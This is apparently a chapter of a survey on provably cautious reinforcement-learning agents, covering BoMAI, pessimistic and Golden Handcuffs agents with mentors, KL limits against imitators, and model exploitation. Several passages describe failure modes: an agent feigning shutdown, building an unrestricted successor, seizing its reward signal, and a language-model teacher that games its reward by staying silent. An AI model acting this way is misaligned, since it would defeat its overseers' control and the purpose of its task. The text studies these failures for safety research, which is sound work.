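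A model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and update it afterwards, when memory use is not penalised. During the episode, it then needs only enough memory cells to track the room. If the reward in a model depends on what the agent's actions cause outside during the same episode, the model must presumably track the outside world too. If this takes three more cells, the model's prior weight falls by a factor of $2^{30}$. A penalty on program length might not reduce its weight in this way, because a short program can generate a very large world.

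Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if its reward for an episode doesn't depend on any effect that the agent's actions in that episode have outside the room. They assume that every sufficiently accurate non-benign model uses more memory during an episode than the true model does. The safety proof depends on this assumption, which they call the Space Requirements Assumption.

The proof begins with the fact that BoMAI's chosen models eventually become accurate and stay accurate. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually chooses only models with no more memory than the true one approaches 1. By the assumption, an accurate model that uses no more memory than the true one must be benign, so the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with benign models also approaches 1.

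The drawback of a small $\beta$ is that it also reduces the prior weight of the true model. If that model needs 1,000 cells and $\beta = 1/1024$, the penalty is 10,000 bits. The true model's weight is in the denominator of the limit on the mentor's involvement, so the limit becomes extremely large. The theorem still holds, but we can no longer use it to say much about how often the agent will need help within any realistic number of episodes.

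#### Evidence for the assumption and its limits

The evidence for the Space Requirements Assumption is slight. Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks from a public leaderboard. For each task, they took the agents that scored above the median and chose the one whose neural network had the smallest memory. They measured memory by the width of the network's largest layer, and the environment's size by the number of variables that describe the task. The widths ranged from 8 units for a pendulum with three variables to 1,600 for a two-legged walker with 24.

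This fits the idea that larger environments require more memory, but two versions of the walking task had the same 24 variables, and their networks had widths of 400 and 1,600. Several of the networks also came from methods such as deep Q-learning, which scores actions without predicting the world. Cohen and colleagues present the comparison only as a sign that experiments can test the assumption. As a closer test, they suggest comparing the memory needed for one environment with the memory needed for a larger environment that contains it.

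The theorems also apply only in the limit and don't establish when the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early that opening the door ends the rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Nobody can run BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

Even a safe BoMAI might not be very useful, because it learns to give answers that convince the operator, and these are correct only to the extent that the operator can recognise a correct answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest asking the agent, in a later episode, for the best argument against its earlier proposal.

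In his later essay, Cohen still considers such a box a plausible way to avoid the fifth assumption. But he expects few developers to go to the trouble of using one unless they are worried about this particular failure or the law requires it.

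## Agents designed to distrust new situations

A simplicity prior over all computable models always gives some weight to models in which an untried action ends in disaster. The dogmatic prior gives them so much weight that AIXI never leaves a bad routine. Several theoretical agents use the same kind of model for safety, handing control to a mentor (a trusted person or program) when they judge the risk of disaster too high. Their designers don't have to list the dangers in advance, because the agents treat anything sufficiently new as a possible danger.

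### Planning for the worst plausible model

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that plans for the worst case among its plausible models. The designers choose a number $\beta$ between 0 and 1. At each step the agent ranks its world models by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds $\beta$. If $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the resulting set, the agent follows the policy

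$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V_\nu^\pi$$

The agent scores each policy by its lowest value across the models in the set, and picks the policy with the highest score. This highest score is the agent's pessimistic value.

In the earlier example of the side corridor, models A, B and C had posterior weights of 0.795, 0.199 and 0.006. With $\beta = 0.95$, the set contains A and B. Model B predicts a reward of 0 in the corridor, so the robot stays at its usual shelf. With $\beta = 0.75$, the set contains only A, and the robot enters the corridor, as the selecting agent did. Once a model is in the set, its exact weight doesn't matter, so a robot with $\beta = 0.95$ would still stay at its shelf if A had a weight of 0.94 and B only 0.06.

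A pessimistic agent has little reason to try anything new, so it learns about unfamiliar actions from its mentor. To decide whether to ask the mentor, it randomly draws one world model and one model of the mentor's policy, in proportion to their posterior weights, and calculates the reward the mentor would earn if both were true. It asks the mentor when this reward exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin. For example, if the mentor's reward is 0.9, the pessimistic value is 0.5 and the margin is uniformly distributed between 0 and 2, the agent asks with probability 0.2. It also asks whenever its pessimistic value is 0.

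Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking the mentor for help tends to zero. Both results hold only in the limit. Cohen and Hutter also assume that the true world and the mentor's policy are among the agent's models, and that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum.

The safety theorem concerns any event $E$ that has never happened, such as a door locking behind the robot. Take the true world model $\mu$ and build a variant $\mu_E$ that agrees with it until $E$ happens, then predicts a reward of 0 for ever. Until $E$ happens, both models make the same predictions, so $\mu_E$ keeps a fixed fraction $c_E$ of the weight of $\mu$. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, $\mu_E$ stays in the set. An action that would cause $E$ then has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent chooses a different action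 or, if every action scores 0, asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the prior weight of the true model.

The theorem covers every event that a program can recognise within the time and memory limits the designers set for the agent's models, even if nobody has written the event down. But $\beta$ may have to be extremely close to 1. If $w(\mu)$ is $2^{-20}$ and $c_E$ is $2^{-10}$, a failure probability of 1 per cent requires $1-\beta$ to be about $10^{-11}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while first, so that the true model gains weight before the agent takes over. If its weight rises to one half, $1-\beta$ can be about $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

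The theorem also allows the mentor to take the step that completes an event. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns 1 while tails earns 1/2. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. An observer testing whether the coin is fair will eventually become 99 per cent certain that it is not, although this would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice. For the theorem to hold here, the toss that brings the observer to 99 per cent certainty must usually be the mentor's. An agent can therefore bring an event close to happening and leave the mentor to complete it by behaving normally.

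### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent, Golden Handcuffs, averages over its models instead of planning for the worst one. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's models also allow a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is a large number that the designers choose. The agent never receives this reward, but it plans differently because its models allow it.

The averaging agent in the side corridor showed how an unlikely model can change a decision by predicting an extreme reward. Golden Handcuffs uses this effect on purpose. Suppose the robot's ordinary work has a value of 0.8, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. The corridor leads either to a reward of 1 for ever or, with probability $p$, to $-L$ for ever. With $L = 1{,}000$, the corridor's value is

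$$(1-p) \cdot 1 - 1000\,p = 1 - 1001\,p$$

This falls below 0.8 once $p$ exceeds about 1 in 5,000, so a very small doubt keeps the robot at its shelf.

If the best available plan has a predicted value of $-1$ or less, the agent hands control to a mentor. In the simplest case, this happens when the probability that disaster starts now reaches $2/(L+1)$, about 1 in 500 for $L = 1{,}000$. The mentor can continue the work, undo the damage or shut the agent down.

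Mentors also do the exploring. At step $t$, the agent starts a period of mentor control with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the period lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$, these periods take up at most about 35 per cent of the first million steps and 5 per cent of the first billion. Otherwise, the agent follows the plan with the highest expected reward, unless the predicted value is too low.

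#### Stopping complexity

To say which moments the agent will distrust, Ebtekar and Cohen use a measure called stopping complexity. Imagine a program that reads the agent's history from the beginning, one symbol at a time, without knowing where it ends. The stopping complexity of a history $x$ is the length of the shortest program that halts exactly when it has read the last symbol of $x$:

$$K_{\text{stop}}(x) = \min\{|p| : U(x,p)\downarrow\}$$

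Here $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and the arrow means that the universal machine $U$ halts at exactly this point.

A moment has low stopping complexity if a short instruction can single it out, such as "halt the first time a door locks behind the robot" or "halt after 1,000 steps". An ordinary delivery in the middle of a long shift has no such description, so a program may have to specify its exact position in the sequence. Ebtekar and Cohen also define a stopping probability, $M_{\text{stop}}(x)$, as the sum of $2^{-|p|}$ over all programs $p$ that halt at the end of $x$. It is at least $2^{-K_{\text{stop}}(x)}$.

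The agent hands over control whenever the stopping probability is at least a constant divided by $L+1$ (their Theorem 5). The proof turns every program that recognises a moment into a world model in which disaster starts at that moment.

Take any model that has predicted the past well, and a program that halts now. A short piece of code can run the two side by side, passing on the model's predictions until the program halts and then giving a reward of $-L$ for ever. The combined model has made the same predictions about the past as the original, so no evidence has counted against it. If the joining code takes $g$ bits, models of this kind together have at least $2^{-g} M_{\text{stop}}(x)$ of the posterior weight. The best plan's value is therefore at most

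$$1 - (L+1)\, 2^{-g} M_{\text{stop}}(x)$$

If $g$ is 5 and a 10-bit program detects the moment, disaster has a weight of at least $2^{-15}$, or about 1 in 33,000. An $L$ of 65,535 then brings the value down to $-1$. The actual value of $g$ depends on the universal machine, so the choice of language affects this agent too.

The same reasoning applies to the moment just after a proposed action. The agent therefore never plans an immediate action that leads to a moment with too high a stopping probability. Either it finds a less remarkable action or a mentor takes over.

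#### How large the imagined punishment must be

Corollary 6 turns this into a guarantee about events. Let $K(E)$ be the length of the shortest program that can tell whether $E$ has just occurred. If

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own plan never triggers $E$ until a mentor has done so. Each extra bit in the description of the event doubles the required $L$, and ten extra bits multiply it by 1,024. Designers need not identify the event, but they do need to guess how complex the worst ones are.

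Once mentors have triggered an event, the protection weakens gradually. The agent can itself cause the $n$-th occurrence only if

$$n \log^2(n+1) > L \cdot 2^{-K(E)-C}$$

If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum, the agent cannot cause the event before roughly its 37th occurrence. The delay lets the agent learn from mentors that something new is acceptable.

The same inequality applies to the very simple event "another step has passed". The agent therefore cannot act alone until the number of steps is large enough compared with $L$. A larger $L$ means a longer initial period of complete supervision.

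Theorem 3 limits how often the agent hands over control for safety. If the true world never gives a negative reward and has prior weight $w$, the expected number of steps at which the predicted value is $-1$ or less is at most

$$\frac{L}{1-\gamma} \ln \frac{1}{w}$$

This is a total for the agent's whole life. To assign a value of $-1$, the agent must expect a negative reward with a discounted probability of at least $1/L$. No such reward comes, so each of these forecasts is too pessimistic, and the evidence shifts weight towards models that forecast better. The prior weight of the true world limits how much of this correction the agent can need.

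With $L = 1{,}000$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $w = 2^{-100}$, the limit is about 693,000 steps. A robot that makes one decision a second would reach this limit in eight days of supervision, though the steps could be spread over a much longer period. To protect against events ten bits more complex, $L$ must be 1,024 times larger, which raises the limit to about 710 million steps, or more than 22 years at the same rate.

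#### How well the agent performs

Theorem 1 bounds how far the agent falls short of its best mentor. The shortfall at each step is the extra value that the mentor could obtain from the current situation. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected sum of squared shortfalls over $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^{2/3} \ln T$, so the average shortfall tends to zero at least as fast as $T^{-1/6}$, apart from a logarithmic factor. The pessimistic agent of 2020 had no such guaranteed rate.

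However, the constants are large. In the full bound, $T^{2/3}$ is multiplied by about $4L^2 \ln(1/w)$, even with a single mentor. With the numbers above, the bound drops below the trivial limit of one per step only after about $2 \times 10^{25}$ steps. The agent may do much better than its bound, but the theorem does not guarantee good performance within any practical lifetime.

The shortfall is zero once the agent is in a trap, as with the sampling agent's guarantee, so the claim that the agent avoids traps depends on the safety theorem.

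### The limits that Ebtekar and Cohen name

No program can compute the agent's predictions exactly. Cohen and Hutter showed how to restrict the models to those that run within a given time, but Ebtekar and Cohen say that the resulting algorithm is still very slow. They suggest that existing machine learning methods might be adaptable if, as has been conjectured, deep networks succeed because they approximate Solomonoff induction. They report no experiments.

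The agent also distrusts new events that would be beneficial. A cure that no mentor could have found is a new event, and if a short program can recognise it, a large enough $L$ prevents the agent from producing it. Lowering $L$ would allow the cure, but also harmful events of the same complexity. More adventurous mentors would help, if someone can show that they are safe.

Safety depends on mentors never causing the bad event, but a mentor may have to take over in a situation created by the agent and other mentors. A careful driver who takes the wheel a second before a crash may still crash. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers need to study how far mentors can guarantee that they won't cause the event.

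Finally, the agent might build a successor without its restrictions. A mentor who then takes control of the original agent may have no power over the new one. Corollary 6 would rule out building the first successor if a short program could recognise that event. But mentors who write and run software as part of their work may already have done things that fit the simplest descriptions of it.

Ebtekar and Cohen nevertheless expect their override to be more robust than some designs for an off switch. One design has an agent plan as if its shutdown button did nothing, so it has no reason to protect the button. But if the agent learns that people expect the button to work and will scrap the agent if it doesn't, it may pretend to be off. Golden Handcuffs also plans as if it would never have to yield, but its own predicted value triggers the override, so nobody has to notice the problem and press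 a button.

### When a learned model replaces the ideal one

Any runnable version of the agent will replace the ideal mixture with a learned approximation. In *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, Suwandi (2026) examines which guarantees still hold. He measures the approximation's quality by $\eta$, the number of extra bits per episode that the learned model needs, compared with the ideal mixture, to encode what happens while a training policy chooses the actions.

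A small $\eta$ guarantees nothing about actions that the training policy never takes, and a planner can be drawn to exactly those actions if the model is too optimistic about them. Suwandi proves that the error in a policy's value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at most

$$\delta(c) + \sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\, c\, \eta}$$

where $\delta(c)$ is the probability that the policy reaches a situation more than $c$ times as common under that policy as in training. He also shows that neither term can be dropped.

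For Golden Handcuffs, the scale runs from $-L$ to 1, so the error must be multiplied by $L+1$. The large imaginary punishment that makes the ideal agent cautious therefore also magnifies small errors in a real one. In the easiest case, the agent encounters nothing more often than it did in training, so $c = 1$ and $\delta(c) = 0$. Even then, with $L = 1{,}000$, using this bound to guarantee an error below 0.5 in the predicted value requires $\eta$ to be less than one millionth of a bit per episode.

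Designers can compensate by making the agent hand over control a little earlier. Suwandi gives a more conservative threshold that never misses a handover the ideal agent would have made. However, the guarantee weakens by a factor of one over the probability of the history, so it is weaker in new situations, which are rare by definition. He also gives a counterexample showing that even if the approximate agent agrees with the ideal agent about when to hand over, it may not avoid the event in every particular world.

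### Why staying close to an imitator can fail

Another way to keep an agent cautious is to let it pursue reward only while it behaves roughly as a trusted person would. Developers often do this when training language models with reinforcement learning, by starting with a base policy that has learned to predict human text and penalising or limiting the agent's KL divergence from it. KL divergence is the expected logarithm, over the agent's actions, of the agent's probability for an action divided by the base policy's. If the agent always produces a sequence to which the base policy gives a probability of 1/1,024, the divergence is 10 bits using base-2 logarithms, or about 6.9 nats using natural logarithms.

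Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this limit becomes unreliable if the base policy is a Bayesian imitator, which averages over models of the trusted person. Because of the direction in which KL divergence is measured, training ensures that the imitator gives reasonable probability to what the person does, but not that it gives almost none to what the person would never do. For example, if the person never presses a certain button but the imitator presses it 1 per cent of the time, an agent that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the person.

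New situations make this worse. For every model of the person, there is a slightly longer one that predicts the same behaviour until some event $E$ happens and a reward-maximising policy afterwards. If $E$ has never happened, the data cannot distinguish them. Cohen and colleagues show that the longer model needs at most

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi) + d$$

extra bits. Here $K(U)$ is the complexity of the agent's objective, $K(E)$ that of the event, and $d$ a small constant for the code that searches for a plan. The third term is the complexity of a number that the search needs, the target value $v$ multiplied by the probability $\xi$ that the imitator gave to the history so far.

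The imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ to the person suddenly maximising the agent's reward. After $E$ happens, the agent can adopt that policy and use a total of about $\Delta$ bits of its limit, however long it continues. If $\Delta$ is 40, a limit of 40 bits allows a million steps of behaviour that no human would show. It also allows the agent to take control of the reward signal where near-maximal reward requires this.

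The Golden Handcuffs agent is cautious because a Bayesian predictor of the world cannot rule out disaster after a new event. A Bayesian predictor of a person likewise cannot rule out that the person will behave very differently after such an event, but this doubt permits the agent to act differently instead of making it hold back.

More training data barely helps. How long the imitator watched the person affects the bound only because the simplest events will already have happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the observation period lengthens, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

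Limiting the total variation distance instead of the KL divergence can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under this limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the agent's reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the person. A KL limit at least excludes anything to which the base policy gives zero probability.

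### The teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model released in 2023. The agent plays a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model plays the student and also serves as the base policy. A separate program rates how positive each of the student's replies sounds, and the agent receives this rating, between 0 and 1, as its reward. An episode lasts 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

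The agent has a fixed KL budget for the whole episode instead of a penalty per token, and its architecture prevents it from exceeding that budget. Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the rating program gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the episode. It used much of its budget at the start. Once the silence had begun, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing used very little of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent used nearly all of its budget on the same strategy but succeeded only some of the time.

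Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Better teacher | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 20-nat agent | base model, 88.7% | base model, 96.0% |
| Base model against 10-nat agent | base model, 84.7% | base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

With a budget of 10 nats, the agent can make an outcome certain even if the base model gives it a probability of only about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 conversations in the training data had a teacher who repeatedly answered a student with silence. If they are right, the agent was further from real human behaviour than from the base model that imitates it. They inferred this and did not measure it.

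When episodes were longer but the total budget was unchanged, the 10-nat agents gave empty replies about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents gave them more often. A complete change of behaviour can therefore occur even when the divergence per token is small, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence.

The experiment supports the claim that reinforcement learning can push an imitator into a simple pattern with a small penalty, most of it incurred at the start. It does not test the claim that reward-maximising plans are simple because they maximise reward, since silence is simple for other reasons. The agent also learned a policy directly rather than planning with a world model. The experiment had six usable runs on one task, with an unusual reward that favoured silence.

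### An imitator that leaves gaps

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with a pessimistic one. It considers a set of plausible models of the person, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it:

$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\alpha_h} \nu(a \mid h)$$

The number $\alpha$ determines how unlikely a model can be after history $h$ and still belong to the set $\mathcal{M}^\alpha_h$. Suppose the set contains two models. One gives the person a 70 per cent chance of turning left and a 30 per cent chance of turning right, and the other gives 20 and 80. The pessimistic imitator uses the lower of the two probabilities for each action, so it turns left with probability 20 per cent and right with probability 30 per cent. It asks for help with the remaining 50 per cent.

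If $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true model, that model always stays in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$. The imitator then never gives an action more probability than the real person does. Any agent within a certain KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the person. If the person would never press the button, the agent cannot press it. Cohen and colleagues describe the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

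The imitator asks for help less and less often, because the sum of the cubes of its probabilities of asking is finite. It could still ask many times. A probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ would meet this condition, yet the imitator would make about 2,000 requests in the first million steps, and the total would keep growing without limit.

Nobody knows how to run this imitator efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. One could instead train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the models might miss the same plausible explanation of the person's behaviour.

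*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* also acknowledges that an agent tied to human behaviour may never reach its full ability. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader objects that the approach fails once someone wants the AI to do something they could not do themselves. People can recognise that an agent has won a game of chess or cured malaria, even if they would never have thought of the intermediate steps. Another reader replies that reward can't always be extrapolated to new situations either. Both points seem right, and Golden Handcuffs has the same problem, although it may combine familiar steps into plans that earn more reward than any mentor would.

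How much help a cautious agent needs depends on how hard its mentor's policy is to learn. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study this without a Bayesian prior. Each round carries some chance of catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise its chance of getting through all the rounds without one. They prove that in general an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an agent could learn when mistakes are harmless, both the rate of asking and the extra risk compared with the mentor tend to zero as the time horizon grows.

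The agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) acts alone in states close to those where it has already asked for help, and asks everywhere else. How it generalises therefore depends on a measure of distance between states, as it depended on description length for the Bayesian agents, and designers have to choose this measure just as carefully. If the parcel-carrying robot compares whole camera images, a corridor with the lamp moved by one shelf may look familiar enough for it to go ahead without asking.

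## Planning in inaccurate models

In most of the examples so far, the competing models predicted the past equally well and one of them was true. But a world model learned by a neural network is usually slightly wrong in many places. The planner searches this model for the plan with the highest predicted reward, and that plan may score highest because of an error in the model. Researchers call this model exploitation. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes it as a central concern in reinforcement learning with world models.

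Searching more plans can make the problem worse even if the model stays the same. Suppose a robot compares a familiar plan worth 0.5 with an unfamiliar one worth 0.3. The random errors in its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.02 for familiar plans and 0.2 for unfamiliar ones, so it wrongly picks the unfamiliar plan about 16 per cent of the time. Now suppose it compares 100 familiar plans with 900 unfamiliar ones, with the same true values and independent errors. The highest estimate will be about 0.55 for the familiar plans and about 0.94 for the unfamiliar ones. The robot will almost always choose an unfamiliar plan and get 0.3.

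### Models that rank policies in opposite orders

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation by how models rank policies. It considers two transition models, $\mathcal{T}$ and $\mathcal{T}'$, which predict the next state from the current state and action, and uses the same reward function with both. If $J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under $\mathcal{T}$, the two models are exploitable when the set of policies under consideration contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

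$$J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal{T}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal{T}'}(\pi)$$

If $\mathcal{T}$ is the real world and $\mathcal{T}'$ the learned model, an agent that compares these two policies in its model will choose the worse one.

Every pair of non-trivial, non-equivalent transition models is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open subset (Corollary 1). A model is trivial if it gives all the policies in the set the same value, and two models are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order. A policy set contains an open subset if it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. One example is the set of all policies that depend only on the current state. The result assumes finitely many states and actions.

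The proof shows that two models with different rankings must order some pair of policies in opposite ways. It rules out rankings that differ only in their ties, where one model gives equal values to policies that the other separates. The proof uses the gradient of each value, which is the change in action probabilities that raises the value fastest. If the two gradients point in different directions at some policy, a small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other. A small step in that direction and another in the opposite direction then give two policies that the models order differently. If the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset, the models must rank all policies alike, because the value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities and its behaviour in a small region determines its behaviour everywhere.

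The corollary does not show that the agent chooses a bad plan. Suppose three policies are worth 0.90, 0.50 and 0.49 in reality, and the learned model estimates their values as 0.88, 0.47 and 0.48. The model reverses the order of the last two, but the planner still picks the best policy. Corollary 2 extends the result to sets that contain only near-optimal policies, but if every policy in the set is within 0.01 of the best, choosing the wrong one loses at most 0.01.

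An agent that chooses from a short list of policies may avoid reversals entirely. In one of the paper's examples, the world has two equally likely starting states, and each state has one action that earns a reward. One policy chooses the right action in both states, a second in only one state, and a third in neither. The policies rank in that order under every possible transition model. Nobody has found general conditions that a designer could use to predict when a finite list will avoid reversals.

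An incorrect reward function can also reverse the ranking of two policies, which researchers call reward hacking. The same theorem covers this case, so it applies to both the transition model and the reward function that a planner such as PlaNet learns. However, if reward depends only on the action, a policy that always takes the same action earns the same total under every transition model, so an incorrect transition model cannot misrank such policies, although an incorrect reward function still can.

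### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

A reversal matters more when both models consider the difference large. Two models are $\varepsilon$-exploitable if they reverse some pair of policies and each puts its preferred policy ahead by more than $\varepsilon$. For rewards between 0 and 1, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that this cannot happen while $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

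Here $\gamma$ is the discount, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ measures how far ahead the agent looks. For $\gamma = 0.9$ it equals 10, which is shorter than the 29-step cut-off used earlier for the same discount. The model's prediction error, $\delta$, is the largest total variation distance between the two models' next-state predictions over all states and actions.

Suppose the designers can tolerate a reversal of $\varepsilon = 1$, equal to the full reward for one step. With $\delta = 0.01$, the safe horizon is

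$$H = \frac{2 + \sqrt{0 + 400}}{2} = 11$$

steps. With $\delta = 0.0001$, the square root becomes 200 and the safe horizon is 101 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore lets the agent look only about nine times further ahead. The trade-off is better if the tolerance grows with the horizon. If designers accept a reversal of a tenth of the largest possible total reward, the same two errors allow about 12 and 1,112 steps.

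No larger horizon would be safe for every pair of models. The proof uses an example like the door that locks behind the robot. One action keeps the agent where it earns 1 at every step, and another has a probability $\delta$ of trapping it for ever where it earns nothing. The learned model confuses the two actions. With $\delta = 0.01$ and a horizon of 11, the safe action is worth 11 and the risky one 10, so the planner loses exactly 1 by choosing the risky one. With a horizon of 101, they are worth 101 and 50.5, so the same one per cent error makes a plan that is optimal in the model lose half the reward in reality.

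Because $\delta$ is the worst error over all states and actions, a low average error in training does not bound it. A model might predict the outcome correctly for a million state-action pairs but assign probability 1 to a wrong outcome for one more. Then $\delta$ is 1, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ the guarantee covers only 2 steps. If the training data never include that pair, the measured error is still zero, so designers who have only training data cannot calculate the safe horizon.

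The actual harm can also be much smaller than the bound. The paper compares two exploitable pairs of models in a world with three states, using policies with the same action probabilities in every state and $\gamma = 0.9$. The largest reversal is 0.66 for the first pair, against a bound of 8.79, and 4.35 for the second, against a bound of 8.52. The first pair has the smaller reversal despite its larger $\delta$ (0.81 against 0.64), so where an error occurs can matter more than its size.

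### The policy that won only in its own dream

The best-known demonstration is in *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018). It uses a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters across a room shoot fireballs that the player must dodge to stay alive. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions. One network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next set of numbers and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this learned game, using an evolutionary algorithm to find parameters that made it survive longer. Finally, they tested the controller in the real game.

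In early experiments, the controller found movements that stopped the monsters from shooting, or made a fireball disappear as it formed. These tricks worked only in the learned game. The model had probably learned little about such movements from random play. The controller could also read the model's internal state, which made the model's errors easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are. The table gives the average scores with the reported spread.

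| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

A random policy scored 210 ± 108 in the real game, so the controllers trained at the two lowest temperatures learned nothing useful. The vanishing fireballs are a clearer case of exploitation than the lowest temperature, because the controller found actions that the model misjudged. At the lowest temperature, the monsters never shoot, whatever the controller does, so nearly every policy gets a perfect score and the controller isn't rewarded for learning to dodge.

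More randomness helped because a trick that depends on one exact sequence of predictions often fails in a noisy game. But too much randomness made the learned game so hard that the controller learned less. This method also adds as much noise where the model is accurate as where it is wrong.

This is a selecting agent in the earlier sense, because the temperature adds uncertainty about the next event, not about which model is right. Training included no explicit simplicity prior. The result in the real game is closer to a capability failure than to goal misgeneralisation, because the controller fails to avoid the fireballs.

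### Ensembles, short rollouts and penalties

A planner could avoid its model's errors if it had an estimate of where they were likely to be. Many agents get this estimate from an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same prediction task. The networks' predictions tend to match where they have plenty of data and to differ elsewhere.

In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) found that ordinary model-based learning tended to suffer from model bias and failed to learn a good policy. Their agent needed both an ensemble of models and an algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. With both, it matched the best existing methods while using much less real experience.

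*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) treats an ensemble of $N$ networks as a crude approximation to a posterior over models, with a weight of $1/N$ on each network. These weights don't depend on description length, so any preference for simple models has to come from the way the networks learn. If that preference is strong, every network might learn that parcels under a lamp earn reward, because that rule is easiest to learn. The networks would then make the same prediction when the lamp is moved, and an agent that averages over them would behave like one that selected a single model.

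Short rollouts are another common remedy. A rollout is a sequence of imagined steps, in which the model predicts each new state from the one it has just predicted, so errors accumulate. MBPO, which Michael Janner and colleagues published in 2019, starts its rollouts from states throughout the real data instead of always starting at the beginning of an episode. Methods that learn from fixed datasets often combine short rollouts with a penalty for uncertainty:

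$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $u$ is the disagreement between the networks, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. MOPO, which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, works this way. MOReL, from the same year, instead changes the imagined world so that high uncertainty sends the agent to an absorbing state, which it can never leave.

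Suppose three networks predict that the parcel-carrying robot would earn 14, 14 and 5 in the side corridor, and all predict 10 at the usual shelf. An agent that plans with either of the first two networks enters the corridor, and so does one that averages the predictions, since their mean is 11. If the agent penalises disagreement by subtracting $\lambda$ times the standard deviation, which is about 4.2, then $\lambda = 0.5$ reduces the corridor's score to 8.9 and the robot stays at the shelf. But if the third network also predicts 14, the disagreement is zero and no value of $\lambda$ keeps the robot out of the corridor.

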